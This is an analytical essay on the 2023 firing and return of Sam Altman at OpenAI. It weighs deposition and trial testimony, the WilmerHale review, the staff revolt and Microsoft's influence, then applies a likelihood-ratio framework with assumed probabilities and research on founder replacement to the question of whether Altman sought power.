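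According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever to assess the process that led to the dismissal. He said it "was rushed", and he thought this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before the discussions about Altman began. He said they seemed somewhat familiar with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to judge how familiar.

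Eddy then went through the memo with Sutskever, who had suggested in it that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know if anyone had followed these suggestions, and he had never discussed them with the other directors. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who was present at meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo discussed, or to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. When asked why he had not approached any of the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He explained that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

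The memo, though long, therefore depended heavily on one executive's account, and the directors apparently did little to check it with others who could have confirmed or corrected it. After they dismissed Altman, Murati herself pressed them for a better justification. The directors' case also rested on their own experiences with Altman, such as the ChatGPT launch. But an allegation like the one about GPT-4 Turbo needed checking, and a conversation with Kwon might have settled it quickly.

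The board also failed to foresee how the company would react. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Sutskever expected employees to cheer. He testified that he had not, but that he had also not expected them to "feel strongly either way." At trial he described the dismissal as a "Hail Mary."

The flaws in the dismissal help explain why Altman fought it. An executive who loses his job without hearing the charges has a grievance whether or not he likes power. The flaws have much less bearing on whether the charges were true, because directors can reach the right conclusion carelessly.

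### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, to review the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The review covered management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and others that the lawyers found themselves. OpenAI published a short summary three months later.

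WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman caused the dismissal. Its findings on procedure support Altman. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilize the company.

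Other findings support the directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public announcement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board, accurately described their decision and their reasons for it. That conclusion counts against Altman's doubts about whether they had given the full reason. The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion.

WilmerHale's best-known finding is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took this to mean that the board should not have fired him, but WilmerHale did not go that far. Conduct that mandates removal leaves a board no choice, and much bad conduct falls short of that. A chief executive could mislead his directors often enough for them to reasonably dismiss him, and a lawyer might still say that they could have kept him. OpenAI's directors could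 dismiss a chief executive without cause, so they were free to fire him for far less than would have obliged them to.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. This is compatible with Toner's complaint that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, if the directors doubted what he told them about safety but had not concluded that any particular product was dangerous. The finding rules out the popular story that the board removed Altman because of a frightening discovery in the laboratory.

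The review has a major gap as evidence about motive. Gerut points out that OpenAI's summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Outsiders would need to know this to judge whether Altman had been evading oversight, but they cannot look it up because the investigation produced no written report, as Tech Brew notes in its account of The New Yorker's article. WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times before the committee made its recommendation to the full board. OpenAI has not published what the lawyers said in those briefings, so outsiders cannot check whether the summary reflects it fairly.

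Musk's lawyers tried to keep the review out of the trial. They argued that it was hearsay, that it would unfairly prejudice the jury, and that OpenAI was selectively revealing legal advice it otherwise kept confidential. The judge granted the request in part.

Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, announced when the review ended that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. Their endorsement is weak evidence by itself, because Altman had made the appointment of a new board one of his conditions for returning. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. D'Angelo, who was still a director, had heard the case against Altman firsthand and voted to dismiss him, so his agreement is better evidence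 than that of his new colleagues. But after what had happened in November, he could still have thought Altman had misled the board and decided that the company was better off with him.

### Why the directors acted in secret

On *The TED AI Show* in 2024, Toner defended the board's secrecy. She said the directors were sure Altman would do everything he could to undermine the board as soon as he suspected they might act against him, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever gave the same reason for keeping his memo from Altman. He thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear."

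Their fear was realistic. Losing one of their four votes would have left them tied. A board meeting probably required 48 hours' notice, which would have given Altman ample time to try to persuade a wavering director. Sutskever did change sides three days after the vote.

The directors had to choose between a careful investigation and a secret one. WilmerHale needed three months and dozens of interviews, and Altman would surely have heard about an investigation on that scale. But the directors could still have made a few discreet inquiries. Sutskever said he had not thought of talking to the other witnesses, and did not claim he had avoided them for fear of a leak.

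Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for how little the directors explained after they told Altman he was out. They no longer had a surprise to protect, but they gave the public only one sentence about candor and no examples. They may have wanted to shield Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots and was now running the company, or they may have worried about a lawsuit. Employees who had never seen the memo had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain themselves. Many people who cared about OpenAI's mission could have sided with Altman in good faith.

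### Whether OpenAI's collapse could have served its mission

After the dismissal, the directors met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

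OpenAI's founding documents give Toner some support in principle. The nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and the company was only a means of doing that. The charter's merge-and-assist clause, which Amodei had tried to protect in 2019, plainly rests on the idea that OpenAI might one day serve its mission best by giving up its own ambitions. Sutskever told the jury that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." He was helping OpenAI defend its for-profit arm, but if the mission is larger than the structure, it is presumably larger than the company as well.

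Her position was harder to defend in practice, because OpenAI's work would probably have continued at Microsoft. By Monday, Microsoft was offering Altman and Brockman jobs, and most of the staff were threatening to leave. If they had all gone to Microsoft, the same people would have kept building the same technology at an ordinary company, with no charity in control. OpenAI's collapse would have served the mission only if it had slowed the work down or moved it somewhere safer.

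The directors briefly considered putting OpenAI under a company they may have thought safer. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, Toner most of all.

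Eddy also asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and about that organization's links to Karnofsky and, through him, to the Amodeis. She seemed to be suggesting that Toner had divided loyalties. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's association, and he said the merger talks came after the dismissal, so his testimony does not support the idea that the directors removed Altman to hand OpenAI to a competitor.

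Altman's "burning building" comparison had some basis. Within about two days of removing him, the directors were discussing whether a rival should run OpenAI, and at some point one of them told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be acceptable. Anyone who believed that OpenAI was the best hope for safe AGI would have wanted to stop this. But Altman's defense depends on that belief, and a founder is badly placed to test it. After eight years building the company, he could easily have concluded that the mission needed the company and the company needed him. He could have believed this sincerely and still ended up resisting any board that disagreed.

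### What his finances show

Altman's supporters sometimes point out that he has no shares in OpenAI. He testified at trial that he had no direct stake but held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and gave early employees equity interests of his own worth several times as much.

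He went a long time without asking for a share of OpenAI, which is fairly good evidence that he was not running it mainly to get rich. By the time of the trial the company was valued at $852 billion, so even a one percent stake would have been worth about $8.5 billion.

Altman's lack of equity is much weaker evidence about his wish for power than about his wish for money. In most companies shares carry votes, and founders who want control keep as many as they can, as Musk proposed to do in 2017. At OpenAI, authority came from the nonprofit's board rather than from shares until October 2025, so by going without equity Altman gave up money but no authority. He may even have gained some, since the rule that kept directors with a stake out of certain votes did not apply to him.

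Founders who want protection from their directors often ask for shares with extra votes. Altman had none, so four directors could quickly dismiss him. Someone who had been planning for years to escape oversight would probably have tried to change that before November 2023, though Altman might have thought he didn't need to if he believed he could manage the board.

His other investments complicate the claim that he had no financial interest in what OpenAI did. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he owns about a third of Helion, a nuclear energy company that OpenAI considered doing business with, and that his stake is worth about $1.6 billion. He also has a stake in Reddit, and the House Oversight Committee has opened an inquiry. Because he had so much wealth elsewhere, going without OpenAI shares was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would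 have been for most people. Deals between OpenAI and companies he partly owns could also make him richer even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

Molo raised the same problem about Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention his indirect interest. The interest may well have been small, but senators asking what he stood to gain would have wanted to hear about it.

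If Altman kept things from his directors to protect his investments, his motive in those incidents was money rather than the mission or ambition. He testified, however, that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had recused himself from transactions as appropriate. The directors knew about his investment in Helion, but according to Toner, they did not know that he owned the startup fund.

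## The case that staff and investors decided the outcome

The pressure reading is that Altman got his job back because employees and investors, for their own reasons, made every other outcome too damaging. His return would then be poor evidence of what he wanted, since he could have been back at work that Wednesday whether he craved control or would have been content to leave. This reading covers only the five days after his dismissal and does not address his accusers' claims about the years before.

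### How the directors lost control

The directors could legally have held out, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the four remaining seats after Sutskever changed sides. But holding out was difficult because OpenAI's researchers could leave and Microsoft owned the computing power OpenAI used.

Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft could continue the work: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything." He said it had the people too, which would be true only if OpenAI's researchers joined Microsoft. He had announced in a statement published by Microsoft (2023) on Sunday, November 19, that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team there. The offer extended to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them,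 according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Employees rarely resign all at once, because each one risks a salary and shares without knowing whether the others will leave too. Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk by letting everyone move together, keep the same boss and continue working on the same technology. Once most of their colleagues had threatened to leave, staying became riskier than going, since anyone who stayed might own shares in a company with almost no staff.

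The directors had little leverage over the staff who were threatening to quit. Their main sanction was dismissal, which would only have emptied the company sooner. Noam Brown, a research scientist who joined the revolt, wrote that "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman came back (Associated Press, 2023).

Microsoft's veto over mergers, which Amodei had objected to in 2019, may also have blocked the directors' alternatives. GeekWire, a technology news site, found an internal OpenAI memo from that year showing that the veto also covered dissolution. Microsoft held the veto because it had provided 85 percent of the partnership's money, and it still had approval rights over major decisions in 2025. So the directors probably could not have merged OpenAI with Anthropic, or dissolved it, without the consent of Microsoft, which was offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

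The Irish Times reports that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. They had some reason to, because some employees did not want to work at Microsoft and Microsoft was not eager to pay for them all. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's share, according to texts that Siegler discusses. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing."

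But the employees had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman invited people to his startup, Inflection. OpenAI's customers were approaching its competitors Anthropic and Cohere. Even if Microsoft had backed out, OpenAI could have lost many of its employees and customers.

### The staff letter

Employees began circulating their letter to the board on Monday, November 20. Press counts of the signatures differ mostly because people kept signing all day. About 500 had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gives at least 725. The best count, which The Irish Times attributes to people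 with direct knowledge, is 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, by the end of Monday. Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, so the true number may be slightly different.

The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. In their letter, they told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI," and complained that they had never received written evidence for the allegations against Altman. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* also quotes them as saying that OpenAI's leadership team had already advised the directors to resign in favor of a "qualified board".

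Murati signed the letter first. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Only hours before signing, she had texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you and why you can't be ceo" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Sutskever signed too, so the two people most responsible for the written case against Altman both demanded his return. Neither has disowned the substance of that case. Signing the letter therefore showed that someone wanted Altman back that week, but not that they trusted him.

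### Why people signed

Some employees were plainly loyal to Altman. Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered them jobs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Scott sided with Altman and was relaying what he had heard, but the Friday resignations support his account. They also show that Microsoft did not start the revolt, though its offer made it much easier to join.

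Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman. Before the dismissal, Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that Saturday that the deal had been in its final stages and was now in doubt. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was going ahead after his return and would involve up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. Gulf News later reported that the sale had gone through at the same valuation, after a delay.

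$1 billion split evenly among 770 employees would be about $1.3 million each, though the actual amounts must have varied a great deal, and some of the stock belonged to other investors. Lightcap's $25 billion estimate, which works out at more than $30 million per employee, again very unevenly distributed, suggests that employees had far more at stake in the company's survival than in this one sale. Microsoft's calculations allowed for matching pay and unvested equity, but employees would have had to trust a promise made over a weekend, so restoring OpenAI was the safer way to protect their money.

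Nobody can tell from the letter how much financial interest influenced the people who signed it. Almost everyone on the staff had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival and almost everyone signed, so there is no useful comparison group. An employee could also have signed to protect both the money and the mission.

In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Her claim is more plausible for people who signed late. The first 500 could not have been sure that Altman would win, but by Monday evening only a very small group had not signed, and Altman might soon be their boss again. Toner was a director, not an employee, and had lost her seat because of the revolt, so her claim does not establish how many people signed out of fear.

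Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the clearest account of signing the employees' threat to join Microsoft without much enthusiasm for Altman. She did not want to work at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety than OpenAI did. She told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up there. At the time, she understood that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. If many others felt the same way, the board might have won by waiting, but it had no way of knowing how many did.

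Murati's reason was similar. Robertson and colleagues report that she testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Murati and Campbell both wanted to save the company, and by Monday only Altman's return seemed likely to do that. This fits well with the view that pressure from staff and investors decided the outcome.

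Toner thinks Murati could have changed the result. Murati had told the directors that she would stay on as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. According to Toner, Murati did not see that she could do much to legitimize it herself by telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize that ..." Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but she has a point that Murati could have made a difference. Microsoft's offer made a mass departure possible, but staff would have had less reason to threaten one if a respected executive had told them on Friday that the board's concerns were real.

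### What Microsoft and the other investors did

Murati told Microsoft of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it. Microsoft's first public statement expressed confidence in the partnership and in her. At 7:42 the next morning, Nadella texted Altman, who was on a call with the board, and told him to call afterward because "I have one idea." By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file the papers on Monday. Altman replied "kk" after Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could use the subsidiary to "support Sam in whatever way is needed."

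GeekWire assembled this sequence from court exhibits, many of which Musk's lawyers chose because they helped his case. Even so, the texts suggest that Nadella came up with the hiring plan himself. They also show that Microsoft had promised to support Altman before he went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. He could therefore bargain knowing that he would still have a laboratory to run if the talks failed.

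Nadella had his own reasons to want the team kept together. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. He said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors. He could have tried to keep the team together under another chief executive if the staff had accepted one, and Microsoft's statement on Sunday said it looked forward to working with Shear. But the staff were following Altman, so Nadella backed him whether he ended up at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

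Other investors had less to offer but also pressed for Altman's return. The Irish Times reports that Thrive led an effort to arrange it, while venture capitalists looked for legal means of forcing the board to reverse its decision. One person at a fund said that legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow", without explaining what form it would take. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit. The legal threat was probably the weakest part of the campaign, since investors had agreed in writing that the mission might cost them their money. Thrive's other role, as the firm about to buy employees' shares, mattered more.

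During the crisis, Nadella told interviewers that "surprises are bad". *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella wanted a bigger say in how OpenAI was governed. When Swisher asked about Microsoft's $13 billion investment, he said it carried significant rights and was not hands-off. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said. Zilis, the former director who works for Musk, told the jury that this meant complete control and called it "terrifying".

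Nadella went on to explain that Microsoft optimized low-level code for OpenAI and built its tools and infrastructure. In context, he was describing how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft, not claiming a right to give it orders. Zilis was still right to worry, because this dependence gave Microsoft most of its influence that week.

### The choice of new directors

Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives in a group text on Tuesday, November 21. Musk's lawyers introduced an unredacted copy at trial, and GeekWire published the names. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Scott gave her a "strong, strong no". Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined OpenAI's board.

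Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 possible directors, but none joined the first new board, according to The American Bazaar. One of Nadella's candidates, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, became a director in 2024. Nadella answered "None" when a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations.

Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Bloomberg had reported over the weekend that Taylor was on a list of candidates drawn up by investors, and D'Angelo was already on the board. Smith called Summers smart "but so mercurial" and too risky, and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry." Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the talks. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft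 could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

GeekWire calls Microsoft's part in this a "shadow veto". That fairly describes what happened to Greene and Gordon, though the texts do not prove that either would have joined if Microsoft had approved. It does not fit Summers, who became a director over Smith's objection. Nadella testified that the board was free to ignore him and that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions. Microsoft was a defendant in the case and had reason to play down its role, but the texts do show Altman asking for its opinion.

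Altman had originally hoped for more than the final agreement gave him. Earlier that day he and Nadella were discussing a five-person board, and Nadella's question about the plan suggests that Altman was going to be on it. Under the final agreement, he and Brockman stayed off the board, and Taylor was to handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal.

The old directors reversed their decision and gave up three seats in return for an investigation that Altman would not oversee as a director. He rejoined the board within four months, so the new board's independence from him was temporary.

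Microsoft got back the partner it wanted without spending $25 billion. Meyer (2023) made that judgment the day after the deal, in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. The people who got least were probably employees like Campbell, who wanted the company to survive with its safety work intact. Piedmont Exedra reports that she testified the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. When one of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up."

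### How much of the pressure came from Altman

Altman was working hard to get his job back by that weekend, but that does not settle whether he caused the pressure on the board or merely benefited from it. The 78 texts he and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning help answer that question. In one, Altman asked her whether it was time to send the employees' letter to the board. Murati replied that it would not matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi."

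Altman therefore knew about the letter before the board received it and was discussing when to use it. The messages Field describes show that he was coordinating with the organizers and thought he could help time the staff's threat, but not that he wrote the letter or had the idea for it. He also told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept, and that they needed to prepare "plan b." He was negotiating together with Microsoft well before he asked its executives about new directors.

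In the same exchange, after Murati told him that things looked "very bad", Altman asked what would improve them and wrote, "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps." This is some of the better evidence that pressure from staff and investors decided the outcome, since he was writing privately to an ally and had no audience to impress. But he then worried that the directors might be preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him, so he may have been thinking about his own legal position as much as OpenAI's welfare. He also did not walk away, and had accepted Microsoft's offer by the following morning.

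Altman's largest contribution to the pressure on the board was agreeing to lead a laboratory at Microsoft, which gave the staff somewhere to follow him. He did not need to persuade anyone to sign a letter. Had he publicly asked the staff to stay and work for Shear, many of them might still have left, but they would have found it much harder to demand his return. He later wrote that joining Microsoft had clearly been "the best path for me and the team", and that everything he did over those days was meant to keep the team and its mission together. That may well be true, but the option he chose was also the one that put the most pressure on the board.

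Pressure from staff and investors explains why Altman won better than it explains why he fought. They could have forced the directors to offer him the job, but they could not have forced him to take it or to set conditions. His conditions are more informative about him than his victory, but they are mixed evidence of a wish for power. He insisted that most of the old directors leave, yet he accepted Summers against Microsoft's advice.

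Altman may have made concessions partly because his position was weak. If the talks had failed and everyone had gone to Microsoft, he would have lost OpenAI too, and would have been working for Nadella. Someone who wanted unchecked authority would have had good reason to avoid that, even if it meant giving up a board seat, but so would someone who wanted to preserve OpenAI's mission.

### Whether loyalty is evidence of motive

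The support of 97 percent of the company's staff is, by itself, evidence of Altman's ability, though some people see it as a sign that he had been building a following to protect himself from the board. Leaders gain loyalty by choosing good projects, paying well and being pleasant to work for, and they would do these things whether they wanted power or only wanted the organization to succeed. The 97 percent also includes Murati, Sutskever and Campbell, who had reasons for signing that had little to do with devotion to Altman.

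Altman's relationship with Microsoft is similar. In 2021 he wrote to its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and by 2023 they had good commercial reasons to rescue him. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, so he would have courted the company even if he had never thought about his own job. He also depended on Microsoft so much that, at the height of the crisis, he was asking whether it could accept his choice of directors, even though it had no vote at OpenAI.

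Toner's allegation that people supported him out of fear would change this assessment if it were substantiated. People who support a chief executive because they fear punishment are responding to how he has used his authority. A pattern of punishing dissent would be evidence about what he wanted, because it would have made opposition harder long before anyone tried to dismiss him. Sutskever's memo contains one such allegation, about Murati, but she was the first to sign the letter.

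## Whether a leader with no wish for power would have acted the same way

Nobody disputes that Altman fought to get his job back. The ambition and mission readings differ over how likely a chief executive with no wish for power would be to do the same. If almost any founder would have fought, the fight is weak evidence about whether Altman wants power, however dramatic it was.

An act is evidence of a motive only to the extent that people with the motive are more likely to do it than people without it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the act if the person has the motive by its probability if the person does not. A ratio of 1 means the act is not evidence either way, a ratio above 1 is evidence for the motive, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

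### A worked example

Using the ratio requires a starting estimate. Suppose someone who has heard nothing about November 2023 thinks there is a 30% chance that Altman has a power motive. This figure and all the other probabilities in the calculations below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them. Out of 1,000 chief executives in his position, 300 would then have the motive and 700 would not.

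Suppose that 300 of 1,000 leaders have a wish for power. If 95% of them would fight a dismissal, that makes 285 people. If 80% of the other 700 would also fight, because they thought the board was wrong or feared for the company, that makes another 560. Altman fought, so he is one of these 845 people, of whom 285, or about 34%, have a wish for power. His resistance therefore raises the estimate only from 30% to about 34%.

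An executive with no wish for power has less reason to withhold information from directors before any dispute has begun. Suppose 300 of 1,000 executives want power. If 60% of them would withhold information, and 20% of the others would, that makes 180 who want power and 140 who don't. The estimated chance that an executive who withholds information wants power then rises from 30% to about 56%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of leaders with no wish for power would leave their directors uninformed. Some executives do so because they are in a hurry or dislike awkward conversations. If the figure is 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the estimate rises only to about 39%.

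| Act (all probabilities assumed) | With a power motive | Without one | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting dismissal | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Withholding information before any dispute | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| The same, if innocent lapses are common | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |

Altman's critics and defenders could agree on how likely a power-seeking chief executive is to resist board oversight and still reach opposite conclusions about him. They would disagree about how likely an ordinary, well-meaning chief executive is to resist it.

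Some of the evidence has a ratio below 1. Nobody replaced the three directors who left the board earlier in 2023, though a chief executive who wanted to escape oversight would presumably have tried to fill those seats with friends. If the chance that the seats stay empty is 30% with a power motive and 60% without one, the ratio is 0.5, and the estimate falls from 56% back to 39%. But the ratio should be closer to 1 if Altman proposed friendly candidates and the other directors blocked them.

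### How founders take dismissal

The assumption that 80% of leaders with no wish for power would fight needs support, and the closest research is on founders of start-ups. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half the founders were no longer chief executive, and four in five of them had not given up the job by choice. A later talk, *When Founders are Replaced* (Wasserman, 2012), said that it took a little over four years for half the founders to be replaced, and that boards had started 73% of the replacements.

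*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) reports far fewer replacements. Only about 15% of the 11,929 venture-backed companies studied, all founded between 1995 and 2008, had replaced at least one founder. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap, since many venture-backed companies fail before anyone has a reason to look for a new chief executive.

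None of these figures shows how many founders resisted. The *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”* notes that earlier researchers had asked founders directly about the nature of their replacement, which was impractical for so many companies. Ewens and Marx could sometimes tell whether a founder had stayed on, and almost 40% of the replaced founders apparently had. Many founders evidently accept a smaller role, though some may have fought their replacement first.

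Wasserman's account of how founders react to being replaced is more useful here than his percentages. He compares replacing a founder to firing a parent and giving the child to someone else. A founder whose company is failing will at least half accept that a change is necessary, while one who has just launched a successful product is "the last person" to be open to the idea. Yet success makes replacement more likely, because the company outgrows the founder's skills. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found a similar pattern in 4,172 Danish start-ups, where replacement was most likely at the worst and best performers.

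After ChatGPT's success, Altman belonged in November 2023 to the group of founders that Wasserman would expect to resist replacement hardest, whether or not they want power. Such founders can also reasonably worry that replacing them will harm their companies. Chen found that companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, although the survivors grew faster. Ewens and Marx used changes in state employment law to separate the effect of replacing a founder from the troubles that often lead to it, and concluded that replacement raises the chance of a stock market listing or a good sale. But they also warn that employees loyal to a founder may leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

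*Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) points out that many founders resign under pressure even though they hold enough votes to stay. The pressure may come from poor results, legal trouble, the public, their own employees or problems in their personal lives. Aran and Pollman say it is hard to quantify how often this happens, but their cases suggest that 80% could be too high for the share of leaders with no wish for power who would fight. If only half would fight, the ratio is 1.9 and the estimate rises from 30% to 45%, a much larger change than the 80% figure produces.

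For Altman, though, most of these pressures favored resisting the board. OpenAI was growing quickly, and its staff and investors wanted him back. His directors were also unusual. Ewens and Malenko found that founders typically control a start-up's board at first and venture capitalists control it later, with independent directors holding the deciding vote in between. A founder who defies a board of investors may never raise money from them again. OpenAI's outside directors had no money to withhold, and the people who did were helping Altman. Many people who would give in to a board of investors would have fought this one, so 80% is probably a better estimate for his case than 50%.

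Founders outside AI have also fought their boards in public. In 2024 the board of OpenWeb, a company that makes tools for moderating online comments, announced that its chairman would replace Nadav Shoval, the founder. Shoval told the whole staff by email that he had not stepped down, then wrote on LinkedIn that the board had dismissed him for calling out "concerning conduct" (Fortune, 2024). Cases like his make the news because the founder fought, so they don't show how often founders fight. But Shoval, like Altman, gave a reason unrelated to wanting power, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was the real one.

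### Founders who choose control over money

Some decisions are better evidence of motive than a fight over a job. Wasserman argues that founders must often choose between being "rich" and being "king." Giving shares and authority to co-founders, experienced managers and investors makes a company more valuable but the founder easier to replace.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, compared founders' control with company valuations in 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups, using annual surveys from 2005 to 2012. He scored each company from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each point was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation, and the relationship was strongest in companies at least three years old. Only 10% to 20% of invited companies answered each survey,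 and Wasserman did not assume in his tests that control caused the lower valuations.

A founder who turns down good money to stay in charge has given up money for control, which someone who only wanted to be rich would not do. But the founder's motive is still ambiguous, as Wasserman recognizes. Founders may keep control because they like it, or because they expect more from the company than investors do. A founder with extravagant hopes for a company would hold on to it even if they cared only about its success.

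Altman does not fit this theory well, because he had no shares to trade for authority and claimed a third goal, the mission. Aran and Pollman note that founders often value control as a way to protect their own vision of the company, which is not a power motive. OpenAI's leaders had an unusually grand vision to protect, so they would probably want a good deal of control even if none of them enjoyed it.

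Anything Altman did to secure his position after his dismissal in November 2023 is weaker evidence of what he wanted before it, because he could have been trying to prevent another dismissal. Lew Cirne, one of Wasserman's examples, apparently did this. Cirne founded a software company called Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of its five board seats. The board replaced him with a professional chief executive, who sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved such a sale, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his dismissal. At his next company, New Relic, he avoided outside money for as long as he could and made sure he controlled the board.

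### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Giving each accusation against Altman its own likelihood ratio and multiplying them all can overstate the evidence. In the example, a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 9 to 7, or 56%. Altman's former colleagues describe four episodes in which he allegedly withheld or misreported something. If each had a ratio of 3, together they would multiply the odds by 81 and raise the estimate from 30% to 97%.

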